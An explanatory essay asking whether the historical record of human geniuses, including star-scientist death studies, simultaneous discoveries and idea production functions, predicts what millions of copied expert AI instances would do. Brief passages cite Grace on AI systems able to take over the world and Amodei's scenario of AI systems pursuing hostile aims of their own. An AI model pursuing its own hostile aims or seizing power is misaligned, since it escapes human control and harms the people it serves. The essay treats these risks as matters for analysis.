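# Does the record of human genius predict the effects of copied expert AI?

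## The question, the argument and the terms

John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician, did founding work in game theory, the mathematics of quantum mechanics and computer design, and helped build the first atomic bombs. People often name him as the standard example of a genius, or exceptional individual, meaning a person whose intellectual output far exceeds that of trained peers. But he could work in only one place at a time, and his skill died with him. An AI model is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies as their computers can handle. With enough computers, copies of a model as able as von Neumann could work on a million problems at once.

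People who want to know how such a model would affect the world often look to the history of exceptional individuals, and they reach two different forecasts. Some expect discovery to speed up enormously, because a handful of people made so many of the great discoveries and AI could provide millions of minds like theirs. Others find the history reassuring, because geniuses seldom ruled anyone and their ideas spread to everybody. Both groups assume that a million running copies resemble one von Neumann in the respects that matter. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, discussed the difference in scale in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She wrote that AI systems that together amount to slightly more than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. A million von Neumanns would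 fall somewhere between the two, and history has no cases in that range.

### What counts as copied expert AI

Copied expert AI means many instances of one AI model running at once, each performing at or above expert level and working faster than a person. An instance is one running copy of the model. For example, when two people question the same chatbot at the same moment, each gets a separate instance. Computing power determines how many instances can run.

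The best-known specification comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It has every interface a remote worker has, including mouse, keyboard, video and the internet. It can work on a task on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained the model can run millions of instances of it, which take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he asked readers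 to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027.

The systems of late 2026 meet some of these criteria, including, or nearly including, the one on numbers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from Amodei's phrase and estimates how many agents (instances that carry out tasks on their own) the coming hardware could run. High-bandwidth memory is the scarce part in AI chips, so Li and Bye converted projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027 into a number of chips, then calculated how many agents those chips could serve. According to the research group Epoch AI's summary in *Economic impact of AI*, they could serve 33 to 171 million agents running the best models at the same time, or billions running cheaper ones. Those chips will have many owners, whereas copied expert AI is a single model. But Epoch AI also estimates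 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they kept that share and used all of it to run agents, the three companies would have between 7 and 51 million agents in total, an average of more than two million each even at the low end.

Counts like these depend heavily on the method. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI compared its own estimate with one that divides a company's computing power by a brain's. OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. A brain needs perhaps 10¹⁵ a second, or nearly 10²⁰ a day, so this second method gives around 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own estimate was about 500 times larger. Older forecasts are mostly at the high end. For example, *Counting AGIs* cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

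Speed is harder to score because it depends on which human activity the model is compared with. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model of 2026, writes 52.8 tokens (fragments of words) per second, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That is roughly 40 English words a second, or a 500-word page in about 13 seconds, which is about 60 times as fast as a typist at 40 words a minute. But AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed. This implies that people think at 10 words per second, so Opus 5 is only about four times as fast. Work in ordinary software is slower still. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. So the interfaces exist and models use them fairly well, but not all work will run at a hundred times human pace.

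Today's models meet the expertise criterion in some fields but not in others. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and by the end of the year they had solved some of the most famous ones. They have done less well at office work. Epoch AI gave models pieces of its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and the planning of research projects, and marked the results as it would mark a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two newest flagships, and none reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These tasks come from a single research organization, and a model that scores 65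 percent on them could not necessarily do 65 percent of the job. Still, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in daily use, formed a similar impression. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which is a lower bar than Amodei's, and found that its remaining gaps no longer take the form of simple errors. Copied expert AI therefore exists in mathematics, but it does not yet exist across most fields, which is what Amodei's definition requires.

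He may also have set his definition too low for the years it covers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that he assumes five to ten years of AIs a bit smarter than the smartest humans and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that limits other than intelligence will blunt the effect. Whoever is right, the objection bears on every argument from history, because we can learn something from the lives of great scientists about minds near the top of the human range, but much less about minds far outside it.

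### Some economic terms

A good is nonrival when any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Pythagoras' theorem is nonrival, unlike a sandwich. A good is excludable when somebody can keep others from it by secrecy, law or technical means, as a soft-drink company does with its recipe. The theorem and the recipe are both nonrival ideas, but only the recipe is excludable.

A spillover is a benefit that reaches people who did not produce it or pay for it. In 1945 von Neumann wrote a description of a computer that stores its program in memory. The document circulated freely, and engineers in several countries built on it without paying him. Value capture is the share of an innovation's total benefit that the inventor, the inventor's employer or the innovation's owner keeps. If a drug brings $10 billion of benefit and its maker keeps $1 billion, value capture is 10 percent. The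 rest goes to patients, insurers and whoever copies the drug later.

AI falls into more than one of these categories. The trained model is nonrival, because copying a file costs almost nothing. It is also excludable, because a company can keep the file on its own machines and sell only the answers. An instance is rival, because the chips running it for one customer cannot run it for another at the same moment. A theorem that an instance proves is an idea, and it can spread freely once somebody publishes it. A person who says that AI "will spread" could mean the file, the running time or the results. A world in which the results spread but the file stays private looks quite different from one in which everybody has the file.

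### The argument in five premises

Writers who find the history reassuring tend to defend one part of the argument and assume the rest. The full argument is as follows.

1. An exceptional researcher adds a bounded amount beyond what others would have found.
2. Adding many such researchers raises the rate of progress less than in proportion to their number.
3. Most of the value of what they find goes to other people.
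4. Exceptional intellect has seldom brought power.
5. Copied expert AI shares the features that made premises 1 to 4 true.

The conclusion is that copied expert AI will bring large but bounded gains, that people will share them widely, and that power will not concentrate. Power concentrates when one person or small group becomes more able to decide outcomes for others without their consent.

Each premise is weaker than it first sounds. Premise 1 is about counterfactual contribution, meaning what a person added beyond what others would soon have found without them. Isaac Newton's counterfactual contribution to calculus is modest because Gottfried Leibniz worked it out independently about ten years later, but that doesn't make Newton any less clever. Premise 2 allows for enormous gains. For illustration, if progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, a million times as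 many researchers would produce a thousand times the progress, which is far less than proportional but would still transform the world. Premise 3 concerns a share, and a small share of a very large total can make somebody extremely rich. Premise 4 concerns the people who had the intellect, not the people who employed them.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee relies mainly on premises 2 and 4. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), he argued that invention needs slow trial and error and that useful knowledge is spread across many firms, so power is likely to "remain widely distributed". He also suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks, a view that AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made outdated. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", rely on the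 same two premises. They hold that real-world adoption sets the pace of change and that intelligence alone does not confer control. Grace uses premises 1 and 4. She pointed out that even with von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. However, she does not accept the whole conclusion and considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

Amodei draws a far more dramatic conclusion from much the same history. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, on the scale of genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He observes that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than random search. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it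 took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes at will. The successful projects were also often scrappy afterthoughts with little funding. He infers that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, so that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He stops short of predicting a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others.

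Amodei relies here on his own experience as a biologist, not on a count of who discovered what. People who make several great discoveries may owe part of the later ones to the laboratory, grants and students that the first one brought them, and a million copies of an AI could not all have those. But his CRISPR example is evidence against the view that others would soon have made the same discoveries. If the idea lay in plain view for 25 years, the people who found it added a great deal. Researchers can try to measure how long a discovery would have been delayed without a given person, and whether premise 1 holds depends on the answer.

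### What an inference from past cases needs

Both forecasts rest on a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. A homeowner uses one when he estimates how long a new kitchen will take by asking the neighbors how long theirs took. The reasoning is that cases of this kind have turned out a certain way, and the new case is of this kind, so it will probably turn out that way.

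Any new case belongs to many classes at once. Copied expert AI is a sort of expert, and experts have mostly not held much power. It is also a sort of workforce and a piece of capital equipment, and the owners of factories and commanders of armies have held a good deal of power, regardless of how talented their individual workers or soldiers were. Surface similarity cannot settle which class to use.

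A past pattern carries over to a new case only as far as its causes do. An insurer can predict a nineteen-year-old driver's accidents from those of other nineteen-year-olds because the causes of the earlier accidents, such as inexperience and a taste for speed, are present in the new driver too. If the nineteen-year-old buys a car that drives itself, the owner's age is the same, but the insurer's old table is useless because those causes no longer affect how the car is driven.

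This is why the argument depends so heavily on premise 5, and why that premise contains four claims, one for each of the premises before it. For each claim, we have to ask why the pattern held among humans, and there is usually more than one possible explanation.

| Pattern in the human record | A possible cause that AI would share | A possible cause that AI might lack |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher adds a bounded amount | Ideas become findable once the earlier work exists, and others are close behind | A person has one working life and can do one thing at a time |
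| Many researchers add less than in proportion | Experiments take time, and easy problems run out | People are slow to train and costly to coordinate |
| Most of the value goes to others | Ideas are nonrival, and rivals can imitate what they see | Researchers publish for credit and change employers |
| Intellect seldom brings power | Power also takes money, allies and office | A genius is a single person, with nobody else of equal ability under orders |

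The human record is a good guide if it resulted mainly from the causes in the middle column, but it may be of little use if it resulted mainly from those on the right. The answer is likely to be mixed. For example, premise 2 could still hold for copied AI while premise 4 does not. A cause can also weaken without disappearing, and the old pattern would then persist in a weaker form.

Another weakness of premise 4 as a basis for prediction is that all the evidence comes from individuals. A survey of individual soldiers would correctly find that almost none of them ever conquered a country, but that finding would be a poor guide to what armies can do.

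### Speed, benefit and control

The five premises bear on three separate questions. Premises 1 and 2 are about how fast ideas come, premise 3 is about who benefits from them, and premise 4 is about who decides what happens. An answer to one question does not settle the others. A company could sell a cure at a price any patient can afford and still be the only one deciding which disease its instances work on next. People often overlook this, as when someone argues that AI cannot be dangerous because its discoveries will be cheap for everybody.

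The atomic bomb shows that the answers can differ widely. Ideas came fast, taking physicists from the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938 to a working bomb in under seven years. The scientists gained little power from it. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the weapon on uninhabited ground before using it on a city, but the government bombed two cities without doing so. Von Neumann's colleagues therefore fit premise 4, but their work gave one government a weapon that no other state had for the next four years.

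Amodei separates the questions when he turns from benefits to risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*. One danger he describes is that a dictator or a rogue company uses the "country of geniuses" to seize dominant power. Another is that the country takes part peacefully in the economy and radically concentrates wealth. A third is that the AI systems pursue hostile aims of their own. Much of the reassuring literature addresses only the third. Grace, for instance, describes a future in which many actors buy the work of AI systems and the money goes to the systems' human owners, so the AIs themselves gain little power. This can reassure readers worried about a machine takeover, but anyone who fears the owners would first want to know how many owners there are.

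## How much one exceptional researcher adds

Premise 1 holds that an exceptional researcher adds a bounded amount beyond what others would have found. Employers of exceptional researchers often talk as if that amount were almost unlimited. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) quotes Google's Alan Eustace, who in 2005 valued one top engineer at 300 or more average ones. Scientific output is also uneven, though less so. Oettl cites Alfred Lotka's 1926 finding that the top 6 percent of physicists produce more than half of all papers, which works out to about 16 times as many papers per person as the rest.

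Figures like Lotka's measure the work credited to a person, not their counterfactual contribution. Suppose a chemist finds a drug in 2000 that saves 10,000 lives a year, and a rival laboratory would have found it in 2003. She gets credit for every life the drug saves, but she added only the 30,000 saved in those three years. She may have added a little more, because the rivals could work on another problem during that time. If they had been thirty years behind, she would have added ten times as much with the same list of publications.

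An exceptional researcher also affects what her colleagues produce, in ways that her publication list doesn't show. She may give them ideas and criticism, or she may attract the grants and attention that someone with a better approach needed.

### What happens when a star dies

Economists have measured a star scientist's effect on colleagues by studying what happens when the star dies unexpectedly. Comparing people who work with stars to people who do not would be misleading, because stars choose able collaborators, who would do well even if the star taught them nothing. But the timing of a fatal heart attack has nothing to do with how well the collaborators' work is going. If their output then drops relative to that of similar researchers whose star lived on, the death probably caused the drop. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment, because chance determines who loses a star,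 roughly as if an experimenter had drawn lots.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) applied this method to American medical schools. They listed 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. On average, each had written papers with 47 other faculty members. The economists matched nearly all of these collaborators to a control, a researcher of similar career age and output who had worked about as often with an elite scientist who survived. They then tracked both groups' publications, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

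After a star's death, the collaborators' weighted output fell by about 8 percent. It still fell by about 5 percent when papers written with the star were excluded, so the loss went beyond joint work. The decline became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. As a check, the economists gave the control group invented dates of death and found no effect.

A star might help collaborators by supplying ideas or by using influence to get them funded and published. The worst losses did not fall on collaborators whose star had sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, as would be expected if influence were what mattered. Collaborators at the star's own institution lost no more than those far away. The subject of the work mattered much more, and output fell by about 12 percent among collaborators whose topics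 overlapped most with the star's. Collaborators of heavily cited stars also seem to have lost more, whereas the size of a star's grants made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas that nobody could fully replace, although they could not rule out that some stars had helped by influencing journal editors.

If 47 collaborators lose 5 percent of their output, the total loss is about what two and a half of them produce. That adds substantially to what the star wrote personally, but it is modest compared with Eustace's figure of 300.

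Some stars have no such effect. Oettl studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who died, and classified the immunologists by productivity and helpfulness. He measured helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked them in the acknowledgments of papers. Compared with the death of a scientist who was average in both respects, losing somebody both productive and helpful cut the quality of coauthors' output by 16 percent, and losing somebody helpful but only averagely productive cut it by 14 percent. When the dead scientist had been highly productive but not especially helpful, a type Oettl calls a "lone wolf", coauthors did no worse than after the death of an average scientist. Conceptual advice and criticism mattered more than materials or technical help. Ranking scientists by publication count would therefore identify the lone wolves but miss many of the people whose colleagues depended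 on them.

### Who moves in afterward

Collaborators are only a small part of any field, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at everybody else. They took 452 elite life scientists who died while still active and used an algorithm that groups papers by title, abstract and subject keywords to identify 3,076 small fields in which those scientists had recently worked. They compared these with 31,142 similar fields whose star survived, counting the papers in each field every year except the star's own.

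The number of papers by the dead star's collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent. Among these non-collaborators' papers, the number that ended up in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number of little-cited papers did not increase. Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the star's papers.

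When a star dies and the star's collaborators publish less, the field's total output need not fall, because collaborators write only about 11 percent of its papers. A drop of a fifth in their output cuts the field's total by about 2 percent, while a rise of 8.6 percent in everyone else's adds nearly 8 percent. The net gain should be a little over 5 percent, which matches the economists' estimate of 5.2 percent for the whole field, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. So a star's death can do lasting harm to the star's collaborators while the field continues at much the same rate and in a new direction.

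Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders waited because they were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. Few of the stars were in a position to keep them out. In the five years before death, only 3 of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel, and another 3 had edited a journal. Yet outsiders' output rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, and by about 4 percent, which could be noise, after the deaths of the rest. Some barriers also seem to remain after the star's death. Newcomers were scarcer where the star's surviving collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the field's funding, although these are correlations and some of them are weak.

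A star's net contribution is therefore smaller than the star's own papers plus the help to collaborators, because the star's presence also kept good work out. It is hard to say how much smaller. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their papers in the dead star's field replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The boost was also largest in fields where the star's group had been losing momentum, and stars may be much less productive in their last years than in the years that made them famous. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) cites the evidence as a sign that science is "reassuringly robust", because fields continue to evolve after a star dies. That conclusion is fair but incomplete, because the counts leave out the papers the star would have written.

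### The expulsions of 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years about 18 percent of Germany's mathematics professors had lost their posts, including John von Neumann. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half their mathematicians, while others lost none because they employed nobody the law covered. The government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, not by how well their departments were doing, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could use the dismissals as a natural experiment.

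In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, in some cases into the 1980s, and rated each department by its members' citations. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

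The established scientists who kept their posts were much less affected by the losses. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) covered physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that losing departmental colleagues, even outstanding ones, reduced anybody's output. An earlier working paper with the same title (2009) did find that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced an average scientist's output, by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. The published abstract does not repeat those figures, so they deserve somewhat less weight, but they agree with the American evidence that working on the same ideas matters more than working in the same building.

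The dismissals did reduce the output of whole departments. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared their effect with that of wartime bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. If the remaining colleagues were as productive as before, most of the damage presumably came from the lost work of the dismissed scientists, whom the departments could not easily replace.

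A department's loss is not the same as the world's loss, however. Most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated, and more of them ended up in the United States than anywhere else. Von Neumann did his work on computers there. The German figures therefore show how badly an institution can miss exceptional people, but they overstate what science as a whole lost when those people moved. (It did lose the work of those who could not get out, most of whom died in concentration camps or killed themselves.)

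### Discoveries made more than once

Deaths and dismissals show how losing a researcher affects colleagues, students and departments, but not how much later somebody else would have made a particular discovery. The traditional evidence on that is simultaneous discovery, where several people find the same thing independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 cases, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together, whether or not a particular genius is born.

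Their list contains only discoveries known to have had more than one discoverer, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all discoveries were made more than once. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), replied that the true share is higher than it looks, because scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them usually drop the work and leave no trace of it. He and Elinor Barber also found at least 32 discoveries in the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers that a total of 30 other people had made independently. None of these discoveries depended on Kelvin, but it took 30 people, several of them geniuses themselves, to make the discoveries he made alone. Merton therefore saw a genius as someone who does the work of many scientists rather than work no other scientist could do.

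Merton had to rely on history books and priority disputes to find simultaneous discoveries. Michaël Bikard, in *Idea Twins* (2020), found a way to collect recent ones by computer. When two teams publish the same discovery at about the same time, later authors tend to cite them together, inside a single pair of brackets, so an algorithm can search the literature for papers that are regularly cited this way. This method relies much less on famous disputes, but it still finds only pairs in which both teams managed to publish.

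In September 1930 von Neumann heard the logician Kurt Gödel announce that any consistent formal system of a certain strength leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. By November von Neumann had worked out on his own that such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. He wrote to tell Gödel, who had already sent off a paper containing this second theorem. Gödel was weeks ahead, but von Neumann found the second theorem only because he had heard the first from Gödel. Their near tie therefore doesn't show how long the first theorem would have taken without Gödel.

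Some people have been much further ahead. Gregor Mendel, a friar in what is now Brno, crossed thousands of pea plants and in 1866 published the ratios in which their offspring inherit traits. Hardly any biologists noticed, so the following decades roughly show what would have happened without him. In the spring of 1900, Hugo de Vries in the Netherlands and Carl Correns in Germany each published the same ratios, and Erich von Tschermak in Austria followed within months. On this evidence, Mendel was 34 years ahead of everybody else, and biologists would have founded genetics without him. He could have brought the subject forward by decades if they had read him properly, but he hardly brought it forward at all because they didn't use his discovery.

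The figure of 34 years could be too high or too low. In 1866 biologists did not yet know how chromosomes behave when cells divide, so they might have made little of Mendel's ratios even if they had studied them. But the rediscoverers had read Mendel by the time they published, and historians still dispute how much they had understood before reading him. If they needed his work, his lead was longer than 34 years.

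Premise 1 is compatible with both Mendel's 34-year lead and Gödel's lead of a few weeks over von Neumann, because both are bounded amounts. It therefore puts hardly any limit on how much faster discovery could go.

### Skill or luck

A few people made many of the discoveries, but Amodei's argument works only if they did so because they were unusually capable. Otherwise, an abundance of capable AI would not help much. His evidence is that the same researchers often make several discoveries.

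If the same biologists keep making major discoveries, something other than pure luck must be at work. If 100 major discoveries were distributed at random among 100,000 biologists, the chance that anyone would receive more than one would be only about 5 percent.

But that something need not be skill. Merton also described cumulative advantage, in which one success brings the money, students and attention that make the next more likely. Suppose all 100,000 biologists are equally gifted, but those who have made a major discovery are 1,000 times as likely as the others to make the next one. Once 50 people have had that first success, they will make about a third of all further discoveries, and an observer would take them for geniuses. If they were only 100 times as likely, they would make about one in twenty. So cumulative advantage can produce Amodei's pattern without any differences in skill,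 but in a field this large the advantage would have to be enormous.

There is good evidence that winning funding early helps scientists win more later. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared Dutch scientists who narrowly won an early-career grant with others who narrowly missed one. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, but the winners received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years.

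Scientists' papers, which are closer to discovery than funding is, show a different pattern. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, reports that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. If each success made the next paper better, the most-cited papers should come mostly toward the end. Sinatra and colleagues describe the citations a paper receives as Q × p. The factor p is luck, which varies from paper to paper in the same way for everyone. Q belongs to the scientist and stays about constant throughout a career, so someone with twice the Q gets twice the citations from the same luck. This supports Amodei's view, though a constant Q could also reflect a lasting advantage acquired early, such as a place at a famous university.

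A cleaner test would measure ability before careers begin. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) comes close by using scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where high-school students from many countries attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. It traces the later doctorates, publications, citations and honors of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Higher scorers did better on every measure. Gold medalists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics programs.

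No laboratory or research grant could have produced those scores, so differences in ability (whether inborn or the result of practice) clearly exist before cumulative advantage in research begins. The test is imperfect because, as Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge in their appendix, a high score could itself boost a student's confidence or help them into a better university. Early talent also doesn't guarantee a Fields Medal. Only nine participants, about 0.2 percent, won one, and even if all nine had also won Olympiad gold, they would be about one in forty of the gold medalists.

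In the same data, participants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer mathematics publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than participants with equal scores from high-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that without this handicap, the participants as a group would have produced about 10 percent more publications and received 17 percent more citations. So some people who could have become known as exceptional mathematicians did not. This matters for counterfactual contribution, because a world with more potential discoverers than actual ones has some capacity to replace any one of them.

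Amodei's best example, the 25-year delay before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes, is less clear-cut than he suggests. In 1987, scientists noticed only an odd repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. Nobody had good evidence that it belonged to an immune system until 2005, when three groups separately matched parts of it to the DNA of viruses. An experiment confirmed the connection in 2007. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published the editing tool in June 2012. Virginijus Šikšnys and his group in Vilnius had submitted a paper with much the same finding that April, but a journal rejected it, and it didn't appear until September.

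The idea of using the immune system for editing was therefore available for about five years, not 25, and the race ended in a near tie. Doudna and Charpentier won a Nobel Prize for a discovery that would probably have come within months without them, so the long delay doesn't measure how much they added. Amodei's forecast could still hold, because it requires only that more talented biologists in the 1990s would have worked out sooner what the repeats were for, and they might well have.

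Overall, the evidence favors a large role for skill. The Olympiad results are hard to explain otherwise, and cumulative advantage would have to be implausibly strong to explain the evidence by itself. Amodei's argument that repeated discovery proves skill is weaker, because most people who have made two great discoveries had more money and better students the second time.

### One person at a time

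Azoulay, Oettl and their colleagues could measure the effects of losing a scientist because everything else stayed nearly the same. The 112 sudden deaths in *Superstar Extinction* were spread over a quarter of a century, in a profession of about 200,000 people. The outsiders who moved into a dead star's field came from other fields that were still working normally. If every field had lost its leading scientist in the same year, far fewer outsiders would have been available, and the total loss might have been much greater than the sum of the individual losses.

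Studies of what happens when a star researcher arrives have a similar limit. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) compared 140 evolutionary biology departments before and after some of them recruited a star. A star who joins one department has usually left another, so this design can measure what a department gains from recruiting a star, but not what the field would gain from having one more.

The stars in *Superstar Extinction* also died late in their careers, at 57 on average, with about 139 papers already in print, and their collaborators could go on using every idea in those papers. The 5 to 8 percent fall therefore reflects only the loss of a star's future ideas and advice. Measuring the effect of a whole career would require knowing how the field would have developed if the star had never entered it. Azoulay and his coauthors wrote that they could "think of no experiment, natural or otherwise",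 that would reveal this. They also warned against applying the later results on outsiders to fields organized very differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are huge.

A million copies of an expert would change the conditions that all these estimates depend on. If one baker leaves a large city, the price of bread hardly moves, but nobody could predict from this the effect of a million bakers arriving. The closest historical parallels are the few occasions when many able scientists entered a field or a country together.

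## What happens when many researchers are added at once

Economists who study long-run growth use a formula to estimate what a larger population of researchers would achieve. They call it the idea production function, and it links the rate of technical progress to research effort and to what people already know:

growth rate of technology = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, usually the number of researchers. A is the level of technology, roughly how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labor and equipment. The constant a only sets the scale.

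The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of their work overlaps, as when two laboratories each spend five years finding the same drug. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size can improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, each further one-percent improvement takes more work than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first.

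Duplication reduces the benefit of extra researchers immediately, whereas rising difficulty reduces it only as technology advances. Suppose that research effort rises a hundredfold overnight and then stays flat, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The growth rate jumps to 100^0.75 times its old value, or about 32 times. By the time technology has doubled, harder problems have cut the growth rate by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3, to about 6 times its old value. Growth returns to its old rate once technology reaches about 4.2 times its starting level, because 4.2^2.4 is about 32.

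MacAskill and Moorhouse take 1.25 percent a year as the normal rate of growth. Starting from there, the burst would go like this:

| Technology level (start = 1) | Growth as a multiple of the old rate | Years since effort rose | Years the same gain would take at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 14 | 88 |
| 4.2 | 1 | 32 | 115 |

The first ten years bring nearly 80 years' worth of progress, and the next 22 bring only about 37. After that, progress is slower than it was before the researchers were added, even though there are a hundred times as many researchers.

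Growth fades in this example because effort stays flat after the jump. The normal growth of 1.25 percent a year depends on the number of researchers growing by about 4 percent a year, which is just enough to offset the rising difficulty (0.75 ÷ 2.4 × 4 percent = 1.25 percent). To sustain ten times the normal growth, effort would have to grow by 40 percent a year, in addition to a large initial jump. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long, since each takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but the number of AI instances could for as long as computing power and efficiency keep improving. The table therefore fairly describes what would happen if every capable person on Earth became a scientist, but it may understate what copied expert AI could do.

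### How well anyone knows the exponents

The main evidence that β is above 0 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. Chipmakers kept the doubling going for decades, but it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell sharply in the other industries, products and firms they studied. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the finding for the whole economy, the effective number of researchers rose roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at about the same rate.

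Later reviewers largely agree with this result. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, compares it with evidence from other papers and offers little dissent. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020), who applied the same method to China and Germany and found a decline there, as in the United States.

The value of λ is much less certain. In the historical data, research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year while progress held roughly steady. This could mean heavy duplication and moderately harder ideas, or no duplication and much harder ideas. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75, a value they assumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5, which leaves a wide range of possible values.

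The value of λ affects the total gain less than one might expect, but it greatly affects the speed. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, a hundredfold rise in effort multiplies growth by 100 at first, rather than 32, and technology doubles in about two years. Growth still returns to the old rate when technology is 4.4 times higher, close to the 4.2 in the table. The historical record is mainly evidence about the ratio of λ to β, which determines how far a given rise in effort will eventually take technology, and it is a poor guide to how fast that happens.

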